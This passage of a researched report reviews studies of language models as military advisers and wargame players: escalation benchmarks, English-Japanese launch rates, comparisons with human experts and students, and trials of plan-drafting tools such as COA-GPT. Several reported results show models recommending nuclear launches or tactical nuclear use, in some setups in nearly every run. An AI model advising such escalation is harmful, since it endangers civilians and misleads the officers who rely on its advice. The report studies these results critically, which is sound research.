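An earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers appears to show the opposite ranking. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 400 scenarios covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The models generally recommended more escalation to the United States and Britain than to Russia and China. When the only options were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia.

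Here the researchers did call the differences biases. *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a summary published by CSIS, the Washington think tank where they work, also says that the pattern reflects the training data. The technical paper says only that it could, and neither publication tests the explanation.

The two benchmarks may not conflict, because they measure different things. The 2025 menus had no nuclear options, and their most forceful choices were attacks, blockades, clashes and declarations of war. The 2026 ranking counts only nuclear threats and nuclear use. A model could advise the United States to use its strong conventional forces and advise North Korea, which is much weaker, to rely on nuclear threats. Its advice to the United States would then score as more forceful on the 2025 benchmark, and its advice to North Korea as more forceful on the 2026 one. The answers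 from the nuclear benchmark are public, so anyone could check this by counting how often models advised each state to use conventional force.

The answer format could also affect the results. The older benchmark told models to answer with a single letter, while the newer one asked for reasoning first, which lets a model bring up doctrine before it chooses. The number of options also changed the results. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when there were two options, but switched to threats when they were included as an option. One model answered a three-option question by proposing a fourth, which was to resume diplomacy while preparing defences. It said it would otherwise choose the threat, so the reviewers recorded a threat.

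Extra sentences had smaller effects than the choice of country. In the nuclear benchmark, the sentences about national survival and a strategic nuclear strike raised the nuclear rate by 8 points for DeepSeek and by 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but did not change it significantly for the other five models. The researchers always added the two ideas together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

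In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland. All eight became more escalatory when the prompt raised the possibility of American coercion. In the English-language games, prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back down almost to its starting level.

### Changing the language

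Most of these tests were in English, so they don't cover the many officers who work in other languages. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* describes a test that put one decision to nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. The model advises Alpha, a country that has armed its nuclear weapons and is in the last round of a contest for resources with Beta, which has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. According to the prompt, which contains nothing about civilians or ethics, Alpha's leaders expect to win. In the three scenarios, Alpha is losing, level or already winning.

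The table shows how often four of the models launched.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Some of these differences are far too large to be due to chance, although zero launches in 30 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 per cent. Japanese made a difference only for models that held back in at least some English runs. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in every language, and Japanese did not clearly reduce launches for any of them. English did not always produce the most launches. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 53 per cent of English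 runs but in all of the French and Portuguese ones.

A follow-up with Claude Sonnet varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93 per cent of runs when it was told to reason in English and 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. The reasoning language mattered more than the prompt language. A poor translation of the prompt cannot explain the drop from 93 to 37 per cent, because the prompt was in English both times.

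The follow-up also gives reason for caution about all such tests, because an instruction that seems to have nothing to do with war changed the result. Claude Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of the English runs when it had no instruction about reasoning, and in 93 per cent when it was told to write out its analysis in English. That difference was larger than the effect of using Japanese in the original comparison.

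Reasoning in Japanese more often included words about moral cost and lost lives. In the English runs where Alpha was winning, Claude Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs whose reasoning used such words and in 11 of the 17 whose reasoning did not. The moral language may have led the model to hold back, or the model may have been likely to hold back anyway and used that language to explain why.

*The Shibboleth Effect* (Mehmetcik, 2026) compared English with Turkish in short games instead of single decisions. Six models played a maritime dispute resembling the one between Greece and Turkey, with ten five-round games in each language. GPT-4o rated how coercive each public statement was, from 0 to 1. Llama 4 Maverick's average rose from 0.65 in English to 0.77 in Turkish, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 0.48 to 0.19 and DeepSeek-R1's from 0.87 to 0.76. GPT-4o was also one of the players, and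 its average showed no clear change.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from the models. Each model played the same part every time, and Llama 4 played the country standing in for Greece, so its harsher responses in Turkish could reflect that role. All the players also changed language together, so a model could have been reacting to what the others said. The safest conclusion from the two studies is that a test in English does not establish how a model will behave in another language, or even in which direction its behavior will change.

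### Why whole games look so much worse

In the nuclear benchmark, models chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers. In Payne's simulated crises, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. Part of the gap is arithmetic, because a game contains many decisions. With two players choosing on every turn, the games in *AI Arms and Influence* averaged about 31 decisions. If every decision has the same chance *p* of nuclear use, and each is independent of the others, then:

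share of games with nuclear use = 1 − (1 − *p*)³¹

A model that chose nuclear use in 2 per cent of its decisions would use nuclear weapons in 47 per cent of games, because each game involves many decisions. That is roughly the rate of the most extreme model in the benchmark. The average over all eight models was about 0.7 per cent per decision, which would lead to nuclear use in only one game in five. Nuclear use in 95 per cent of games would require a rate of about 9 per cent per decision.

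The two experiments do roughly agree on nuclear threats, although their categories don't match exactly. The benchmark's average rate for threats and use combined was about 14 per cent. At that rate, 99 per cent of games with 31 decisions would include at least one nuclear threat or strike. Payne found nuclear signalling by at least one side in every game.

The assumption of independence fits nuclear use poorly because strikes tend to come in clusters. A side that has used one nuclear weapon may use another, and its opponent may reply. For a given average rate, clustering means that fewer games include any nuclear use. If strikes came in bursts of four, a rate of 2 per cent would produce nuclear use in only about 14 per cent of games. Correcting for this would widen the gap.

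The assumption of one fixed rate is a bigger problem, because a strike can become far more likely as a game goes on. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in every deadline game it played, but in the benchmark it chose nuclear use in less than one in 10,000 answers. At that rate, it would use nuclear weapons in roughly one deadline game in a thousand, since those games averaged 11 turns. The number of decisions therefore explains almost none of the difference between the games and the benchmark. Payne's accident rule and his counting of some threats as tactical use explain only a little of it.

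The length of a game does not by itself explain whether models are cautious or dangerous. The Japanese-language test, like the benchmark, involves just one decision, yet GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 per cent of runs. That test and Payne's deadline games both have a final turn, when a strike can win and nothing comes after it. The benchmark's scenarios also stop at the decision, but they don't rule out later consequences.

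A figure such as "GPT-5.2 recommends nuclear use 0.01 per cent of the time" therefore applies only to the set of scenarios tested. Someone could honestly report almost any rate for the same model by choosing different scenarios.

### Why more runs do not remove a bias

Asking a model many times and averaging the answers is a sensible way to deal with inconsistency. It does not correct an error that the model makes every time. Suppose the right answer to a numerical question is *t*, and the model's answers vary around a long-run average of *m*. The *bias* is *m* − *t*, and the *variance* measures how widely the answers scatter around *m*. If someone averages *n* independent answers, the expected squared distance from the right answer is:

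mean squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

More runs shrink the second term. The first term doesn't contain *n*, so no number of runs affects it.

For example, a staff asks a model how long an enemy will take to repair a bombed runway. New munitions have raised the true time to 10 days. Most of the model's training text describes older attacks, and the model's answers average 6 days with a standard deviation of 3. The bias is −4 and the variance is 9. The typical error in the table is the square root of the mean squared error.

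| Runs averaged | Bias² | Variance / *n* | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 9 | 5.0 days |
| 9 | 16 | 1 | 4.1 days |
| 100 | 16 | 0.09 | 4.0 days |
| No limit | 16 | 0 | 4.0 days |

The first few repeats help a little, but the next thousand add nothing useful. Extra repeats may even do harm, because a hundred answers averaging very close to 6 look more trustworthy than one answer of 6. The staff could easily mistake a precise estimate of the model's average answer for a precise estimate of the repair time.

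The same formula applies to escalation bias if *t* is the rate at which a comparison group chooses force. Repeated runs can measure the model's rate very accurately, but the nuclear benchmark has no human answers from which to calculate *t*.

Asking several models instead of one can reduce biases that differ between them, but it can't remove biases they share. Models that learned from much the same text could easily share a mistake about runways. Seven of the eight models in the nuclear benchmark chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, but we can't tell from their agreement alone whether they were responding sensibly to North Korea's position or had all absorbed the same exaggeration.

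## Comparisons between language models and human players

Judging whether a model is too ready to use force requires knowing how ready people are in the same position. Researchers can't learn this from real crises, because they never repeat and no government has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Wargames with human players are the nearest substitute.

### How people play with nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, senior American officials took part in many wargames in which nuclear war was possible. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used the declassified records to study whether they would use nuclear weapons and how they explained their choices. Surveys had cast doubt on whether the American public shares a taboo against nuclear use, but the public doesn't make the decision, as the Belfer Center's *The Elite Taboo Against Using Nuclear Weapons* points out. The officials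 tended to avoid using nuclear weapons. Some feared retaliation, while others worried about their reputations or thought that conventional weapons would work better.

Those reasons make some of the alarming model results harder to interpret. In the test that compared English with Japanese, the enemy could not retaliate, and the game ended before a bad reputation could do any harm. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run, but nobody appears to have given human players the same prompt, and they might also launch far more often than Pauly's officials did.

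No single human rate would be a fair comparison for the 95 per cent in Payne's games. Cold War wargames almost never repeated a scenario from the same starting point, so a rate calculated across them would mix many different problems. Experimental wargames put many teams through one scenario, but the resulting rate applies only to that scenario, just as a model's rate applies only to the scenario it played.

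A model that matched human players could still be more warlike than a real government. League and Dawson note that games put pressure on players to act that does not exist in reality. Panda and Reddie note that research on nuclear decisions favours situations where leaders are already considering nuclear use.

Researchers began replacing wargame players with computers early on. In the mid-1950s, two groups at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, each ran a "Cold War Game". According to War on the Rocks' *MAD COWs and Practical Wisdom*, the mathematicians' version treated the ethics of nuclear war abstractly to get reproducible results, while the social scientists' version reflected ethical concerns and produced less certain outcomes. Emery (2021), in *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, compares these physically played games with the computer-based ones that soon followed.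 According to Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, he found that play in the computer-based games was more "rational" but also involved more nuclear use, supposedly because computers lack moral values and empathy.

That explanation is only an assumption. Replacing people with a program also meant reducing the crisis to quantities the program could handle, which may have mattered as much as the program's lack of a conscience. The finding also does not carry over directly to language models, because their training text is full of moral argument.

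### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues compared the choices that people and language models made in the same wargame, which the two groups played separately. The 214 human players had academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and played in 48 teams. An earlier version of the paper had 107 players. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all long superseded.

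In the game, Chinese militia boats are harassing an American carrier group near Taiwan, and each team plays the senior officials who advise the president. On the first move, the team sets rules of engagement for a new AI system that can choose targets and fire. On the second, the system has misfired and killed Chinese fishermen, and the team plans a response. The two moves offer 21 actions, none of which mentions nuclear weapons. A single model wrote the discussion among a team's six members and then stated the team's choices. The researchers ran 80 such games with each setup.

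GPT-3.5 matched human players on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that the difference between how often the model and people chose an action was not statistically significant. With this many teams, two rates near 50 per cent could be up to 18 percentage points apart and still count as a match. The count also gives every action equal weight. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it ordered ships to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than either of the other models did.

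The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and more cautious in others. On the first move, all three were more likely to tell ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI system choose targets for a human to fire at. On the second move, all three were more likely than the experts to increase defence production. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reserves or starting a draft, and GPT-4o favoured clandestine operations.

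The comparison also depended on how the researchers prompted the models. They scored each team by subtracting its de-escalatory actions from its aggressive ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose more aggressively, and scored closer to the experts, when they wrote out a discussion first than when they stated their choices directly. Longer discussions led GPT-4o to choose more aggressively than people did. The score is crude because it counts 12 of the 14 actions on the second move as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and preserving the status quo. Still, a tester who left out the discussion could reach a different conclusion about the same model.

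An instruction that sounds cautious could also increase the use of force. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. Adding these to the briefing raised the rate at which GPT-3.5 fired at Chinese vessels by 17 percentage points, perhaps because the model gave most weight to the first priority. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it became less likely to choose two of the orders to hold fire.

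The researchers described every player on some teams as a strict pacifist and every player on others as an aggressive sociopath, but found no significant change in any model's choices. The simulated discussions had a "farcical harmony", with each character speaking about once and rarely disagreeing, even when instructed to. This uniformity is a serious defect in a substitute for human players, because a wargame's sponsor usually wants to see how different people handle the same problem. Newer models may do better, as may using a separate model for each player, which the researchers did not test.

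The game also contained a small version of the changed-fact test. Some teams learned that the AI system assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others that it did so 95 to 99 per cent of the time. This made no significant difference to the experts' choices or to any model's, though experts and models both responded when China's behaviour changed. With only about 24 human teams in each accuracy group, the experiment could have missed any effect smaller than nearly 30 points. But if the experts did ignore the system's accuracy, a model that matched them would have the same fault.

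### Students and newer models

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with students at American universities who had taken part in four training simulations, about the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire in the United States. Each group played a government or organisation and chose one economic, one security and one political action per round, from menus of three to six options. All the simulations except the wildfire had a second round.

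The table shows how often each model chose the same action as the students.

| Model | Round one (63 decisions) | Round two (45 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Random choice would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, depending on the number of options. Four of the models therefore agreed with the students clearly more often than chance in round one, but in round two agreement was close to chance.

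The researchers suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complex. A simpler explanation is that only the students could react to the results of round one. They heard and discussed those results before making their next choices, while the published prompt asked each model to choose for every government in both rounds at once.

It is also hard to say whether 54 per cent is high, because the comparison has only one student choice for each decision and doesn't show how often a second group of students would have agreed with the first. If two groups typically agreed on half their decisions, Gemini would be about as close to the students as other students were. Overall agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.41 among the models and only slightly lower, at 0.39, when the researchers included the students.

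The severity of the chosen actions rose from round one to round two for the students and for every model. The instructors who rated the actions used "severity" to mean something broader than force, so this rise may not be escalation. On the American menu for the Taiwan simulation, they gave lifting all tariffs on Chinese goods the same "High" rating as conducting military operations against China. A government that made larger and larger concessions would therefore receive rising severity ratings.

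The models justified their choices in cooperative language, which Solopova and colleagues take as a sign of a shared stabilising outlook. The most common main argument for each model, at 34 to 38 per cent, was "strategic stability and de-escalation". The researchers define that category to include deterrence and the balance of power, so it could cover an argument for naval exercises to frighten an opponent. Their scale counts the category as strategic rather than cooperative, along with economic arguments, which made up another 17 to 21 per cent. More than half of the main arguments were therefore strategic by the researchers' own definition, and it is unclear why every model came out as cooperative.

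### Why these results look so much milder

The students' simulations and Payne's nuclear games used closely related models. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game it played in Payne's study, but in the Taiwan simulation it and the students both chose sanctions on Communist Party members, the mildest economic option available to the American side. No model chose the harshest economic option, a complete halt to exports of semiconductor technology.

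The rules probably explain much of the difference. The sample menu for the Taiwan simulation offers several forms of diplomacy and no nuclear options, and the students, unlike Payne's models, had no territorial contest to win. The comparison with students therefore gives some reassurance about ordinary diplomacy but almost none about a nuclear crisis. Researchers would need to have people play Payne's game under the same rules to find out whether his models showed escalation bias.

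The comparison also depends on which people are chosen. The students were not commanders, and officers might have chosen more force or less. The students had a short presentation and some reading, and they would not have to live with the consequences of their decisions. Students also learn about international politics from much the same published material as the models, so agreement between them could reflect a shared mistake. Lamparth's experts are a better comparison for military use, although the sample leaned toward an American perspective.

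### The Marine Corps tournament

The US Marine Corps has arranged a tournament in which people play against an AI system. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) quotes an October 2026 announcement in which the Corps invites military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors to play online against an "autonomous agent" in simulated battles involving drone swarms and carrier groups. The tournament was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so there are no results yet.

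According to the announcement, the company Strategy Robot built the tournament opponent with methods from computational game theory, which it uses to generate and adapt plans against a thinking adversary. The opponent therefore does not appear to be a language model. A separate tool uses a language model to discuss players' strengths and weaknesses with them after a game. The tournament's results will reveal very little about whether language models are warlike.

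A tournament between Marine officers and an AI system could reveal something about anchoring in people as well as machines. If the AI system repeatedly won with a move that no officer had considered, the officers' training might have narrowed their choices. The organisers would first have to rule out a quirk in the software, because a system that exploited an outdated detection range could beat every Marine and still give bad advice about a real drone swarm.

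### How people reason from past wars

Most evidence about historical anchoring in people comes from historians and psychologists. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders learn most from events they lived through early in their careers and that had major consequences for them or their country. The last big war often meets these conditions. Jervis also observed that people pay more attention to what happened than to why, which makes it easy to apply a lesson where the original causes are missing.

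Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines how this worked in 1965, when the United States decided to bomb North Vietnam and send large ground forces to the South. American officials drew on three earlier episodes:

- *Munich*, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, suggested that concessions would invite more aggression.
- *Korea* suggested that American troops could save a southern state from a communist northern one. It also suggested that China might join the war if they went too far, as it had in 1950.
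- *Dien Bien Phu*, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggested that a Western army could lose.

Khong argues that these analogies shaped the decisions and were not just excuses for them. His best evidence is the form the intervention took. Fear of another Chinese intervention explains why the United States bombed gradually and did not invade the North. A general wish to contain communism might explain why it fought, but not why it fought in this way.

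One official did point out how the facts had changed since the Korean War. In a 1964 memorandum, George Ball, the under secretary of state, wrote that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam's government was weak and its war was largely an insurgency. Ball thought France's experience was a better guide, but his arguments did not change the policy. The unchanged policy resembles the reciting model's advice in the altered 1812 scenario. But this is a single case, which scholars study partly because it ended badly, so it can't show how often officials reason this way.

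In a more controlled experiment, published in 1981, the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked political science students what the United States should do about an invented crisis and varied details that should not have mattered. Refugees fled in boxcars in one version, which recalled the Second World War, and in small boats in another, which recalled Vietnam. Students given the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention. Researchers could easily give both versions to a language model and compare the size of the shift in its answers with the students'.

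There is not yet a good basis for saying that models anchor on past wars more than people do, but they may well anchor differently. If Jervis is right, officers of different ages and nationalities will draw on different wars and can argue about which one applies. A language model has no formative war, and every copy learned from the same text, so a staff that consulted ten copies could get the same analogy from all of them.

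### Does a wargame need people?

Panda and Reddie think that running wargames between models misses the purpose of wargaming, which is to study human judgment rather than to find the best strategy. Wargames can show, for example, which intelligence a player ignores and whether working in a team makes people more aggressive. Much of their value comes from the discussion afterwards, when players explain what they were thinking. A game between models has no human players to do this, and no one can yet say reliably why a model made a particular move.

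League and Dawson accept that such games reveal little about how people would fight. But they would define wargaming as the study of "decision-maker cognition", not only human cognition, because teams of people and AI systems will probably make future decisions. If a president's advisers rely on a model, a game without the model leaves out part of the decision. They also argue that AI players should be compared with human players, not with perfection, since human players vary in ways that no experiment can fully control.

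Cohen (2026) is more sceptical in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*. She argues that professional wargames exist to model human decisions, so using a language model as a player makes them less realistic. A model has no grudge against the facilitator or liking for certain players, and it does not forget things as people do. She allows an exception if leaders expect to hand strategic decisions to language models. League and Dawson have a similar situation in mind, although they expect shared decisions more than a complete handover.

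The disagreement over the word "wargame" is not new, and it matters less than it seems. Levin and Builder (1982), in *New Methods for Strategic Analysis*, described a RAND project to automate every part of a political-military wargame, including the players. They wanted machine players with explicit, reproducible reasons that analysts could debate. Today's language models are much more flexible, but their stated reasons explain their actions less reliably.

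The sceptics have the better case on whether language models can predict how human leaders would behave. League and Dawson point out that a researcher can specify an AI player's background in a prompt, which would be an advantage over human players if it worked. But Lamparth and colleagues found that AI players described as pacifists and as sociopaths played alike. Anyone who wants to use newer models this way should first show that changing a player's description changes its play, and that the changes match differences between real people.

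League and Dawson are right that the model belongs in the game when the aim is to predict how a staff with an AI adviser would behave. Researchers can't predict this from games played only by people or only by models, because the result depends on how officers respond to the advice. A useful experiment would put similar teams of officers through the same crisis with and without the model, and also have the model play it alone. A model that looked aggressive alone might do little harm if officers usually rejected its most forceful suggestions, while a milder one could have more effect if they followed its advice without much thought.

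## Trials of tools that draft military plans

Armed forces are more likely to have a language model draft plans for officers to check, change or reject than to put it in command. Laboratories, staff colleges and combat units have tried such tools since 2024. Their trials mostly measured how fast the tools worked and whether the plans looked workable. Neither measure shows whether a plan suits a war that differs from those the tool's data came from.

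### Where a tool enters the planning process

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into four steps. The staff analyses the mission, working out what it has to achieve, with which forces and under what limits. It then develops several courses of action (COAs) and tests them by wargame or simulation, and the commander chooses one. Throughout, intelligence officers study the ground, the weather and the enemy, and forecast what the enemy will do. Park and colleagues warn that plans based on a wrong forecast of the enemy may fail.

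An outdated assumption does different damage at each step of planning. In mission analysis, an old estimate of the enemy's air defences would distort every plan that followed. In course of action development, a tool biased towards familiar manoeuvres would narrow the commander's choice. In testing, an old loss rate could cause the plans to be ranked wrongly, even if one of them was excellent.

### COA-GPT and its StarCraft score

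The best-documented drafting tool is COA-GPT, which the US Army Research Laboratory first built around OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since superseded. Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, tested it on an invented mission in which an armoured task force has to cross a river and capture an objective on the far side. It works as follows:

1. The prompt gives the model some military doctrine, the mission, the locations of four bridges, and the position of every friendly and enemy unit.
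2. The model writes a plan with a short rationale and one order for each of the 16 friendly units. A unit can either move to a point, fighting anything it meets, or attack a particular enemy unit.
3. An officer looks at the plan on a map and asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites it.
4. A modified version of the computer game StarCraft II plays out the plan and scores it.

The prompt contained fewer than 100 words of doctrine. They listed six forms of manoeuvre, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones, with almost no explanation. That is far too little to teach a model how to fight, so most of the tactical knowledge in the plans must have come from GPT-4's training.

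Without human help, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than earlier reinforcement-learning agents, the best of which had trained on 112,000 simulated battles. After human revision, the best version's average score was only 3.4 per cent below a human expert's, even though the expert could give new orders throughout the battle and COA-GPT gave one set at the start. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other methods. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most enemy units.

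Goecks and Waytowich applied the same human revisions to every plan to make the comparison fair. One instruction sent both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The other sent a scout to one bridge and split most of the remaining force into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. A person supplied these main tactical ideas in the revised plans. The improvement therefore shows that the model could carry out a good suggestion, which is useful in a staff assistant, but not that it could come up with one.

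The effective sample was also small. Each version produced five plans, and each plan was run ten times in StarCraft II. Because the game is mostly deterministic, the 50 runs for each version give little more information than five would, one for each plan.

The scoring rewards a style of fighting that accepts heavy losses. A plan gained 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed, and it lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed. A force that got all 16 units across, destroyed all 17 enemy units and lost all of its own would still score 170 points. The published rules list no extra points for capturing the objective.

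The enemy's ground units moved to fixed positions at three crossings and fired at whatever came within range, while its aviation flew a fixed patrol. This made planning easier, because a plan that relied on the enemy staying in place could do well. Goecks and Waytowich call this representation simplistic and want later versions to include enemy commanders with their own intentions.

Soldiers tried a newer version of COA-GPT in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California, during Project Convergence Capstone 6, a large Army exercise. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders could sketch on a shared map to show the system what they wanted. The Army hopes to cut planning from days or hours to seconds. The account, published during the exercise, gives no measured results. Researchers can now swap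 the system's components, including its AI, so the scores from 2024 are a poor guide to how well the current version plans.

### The Air Force's sprints

The US Air Force has published more numbers. In its DASH experiments, software teams had about two weeks to build tools for one part of battle management, and the Air Force compared the results with the work of human crews. A larger experiment in May 2026, MASH, combined three such tools. The table draws mainly on Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, and DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

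| Experiment | Task | Speed and output | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, 2025 | Identify possible actions against a target | About seven times faster than people | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in 8 seconds; people made 3 in 16 minutes | "On par" with people, but some plans unworkable |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build full COAs with supporting forces | Up to 90% faster than people, who took 19 minutes | Best tool 97% viable; people 48% |
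| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time one had taken | Analysis still under way |

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) claims that the machine's accuracy in DASH-2 was on par with people's. But Major General Robert Claude, who was on the team that ran the experiment, told reporters that the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". He gave the example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Both accounts could be true if the human plans were often faulty too, as they were in DASH-3.

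The infrared mistake happened because the tool failed to take the weather into account. It isn't historical anchoring, since armed forces have known for decades that cloud interferes with infrared sensors. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, General Claude blamed the short development time, which left no time for checks. He may well be right, and more time would probably fix errors that the developers know to look for.

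When tools produce more plans, people have more to check. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. For one tool, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised that above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 plans would be invalid. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 300 would need 50 minutes, and ten seconds is not long enough to notice a mismatch between a sensor and the weather.

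### What 97 per cent viable means

In DASH-3, American, British and Canadian personnel faced harder problems. Some were standard tasks, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were less familiar, such as protecting a disabled, drifting warship. Several things widened the gap between 97 and 48 per cent, so it is less decisive than it looks.

- The 97 per cent belongs to the best tool, while the 48 per cent describes human performance in general. Seven teams built tools, and a fair comparison would set the average tool against the average crew, or the best against the best.
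- Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that it deliberately took people outside their normal training. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- The participants worked with unclassified approximations of weapons data instead of the real figures they knew.
- The company with the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

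These caveats come from Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Neither that article nor Henley's official account identifies who judged the plans or defines "viable and tactically valid". The simulation also did not fully include weather, which had caused trouble in DASH-2. Organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually, so the higher score is not evidence that the tools had learned to deal with cloud.

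The experiment offers some evidence against the worry about anchoring. People and tools received the same 20 or so pages of new material, including spreadsheets of each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. People tended to forget or misremember the details under pressure, while the best tools kept track of them. An experienced officer who forgets a new figure will probably fall back on an old one, so in this case a tool could rely less on the past than a person would.

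The Air Force did not report what the tools did when a new figure conflicted with common knowledge. Organisers could have tested this by cutting one missile's success rate in the spreadsheet from 70 to 10 per cent and checking whether the plans stopped using that missile. Judges who marked the plans against the same spreadsheet would learn whether the tools followed the briefing, but they could still rate a plan as valid when the briefing's figures were out of date.

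In MASH, the output of one tool became the input of the next, so errors could build up. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only 73 per cent of the time. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley calls the airmen and guardians (members of the Space Force) who used the tools "expert evaluators". They gave feedback to developers sitting behind them, who changed the software in response. That is a good way to improve a product, but after helping to shape the tools for two weeks, the evaluators were no longer independent judges of them.

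None of these experiments measured escalation bias. In DASH-2, for instance, the weapon-matching task began after someone had decided to destroy the target, so a tool couldn't score better by advising the crew to leave it alone.

### Staff colleges and battalion planning

At the US Army Command and General Staff College, 14 students carried out a mission analysis in the usual way while two others did the same job with AI agents. The pair used a platform from the data company Palantir, running models roughly equivalent to GPT-4.1. According to Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026), the larger group took about five hours (70 person-hours), while the pair took two hours (4 person-hours), including an hour to set up the agents.

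The grading was odd, though, because a score of 100 per cent meant an exact match with the human staff's products. The AI briefing scored 60 per cent, or 90 per cent excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. By this standard the AI team could never beat the human staff, and noticing a danger that all 14 students missed would have lowered its score. The article praises the agents' mission statement as clearer than the students' version, but greater clarity could not raise the score.

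The instructions also stressed following doctrine closely. An agent that does so will compare well with students who are still learning the same manual. A staff college has sound reasons to teach doctrine, but it is a poor place to test whether that doctrine still works.

In *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*, Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) tackled the next step, COA development for a battalion. They used another Palantir platform to train a model further on operational manuals and other military documents, then tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The model produced effective plans for some scenarios, but its outputs were inconsistent and it handled graphics badly. Unlike putting manuals in the prompt, training on them may also leave old doctrine in the model until someone retrains it.

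Officers have so far used these tools more to understand a problem than to decide what to do. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025), by a teacher and a graduate of the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, describes four planning exercises in which a few students had access to a language model. Surveys and usage records showed that students used it most during mission analysis. In later steps they often asked each other instead. The few who kept using the model reported better answers, perhaps because they had become more skilled or because the disappointed users had given up.

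A combat brigade had a similar experience, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. Its executive officer used an AI tool to generate hard questions about the plan, such as what would happen to the artillery's schedule if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The tool "took a back seat" when the staff developed courses of action. An outdated assumption probably does less harm in a question than in a plan, because officers still have to work out the answer. It can still do harm if the tool's questions leave out a threat that was rare in earlier wars.

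### Full marks for repeating an assumption

Much of this testing has the same flaw. The scoring system contains assumptions about war, and a tool's plans score well because they fit those assumptions. The high scores then look like evidence that the plans would work.

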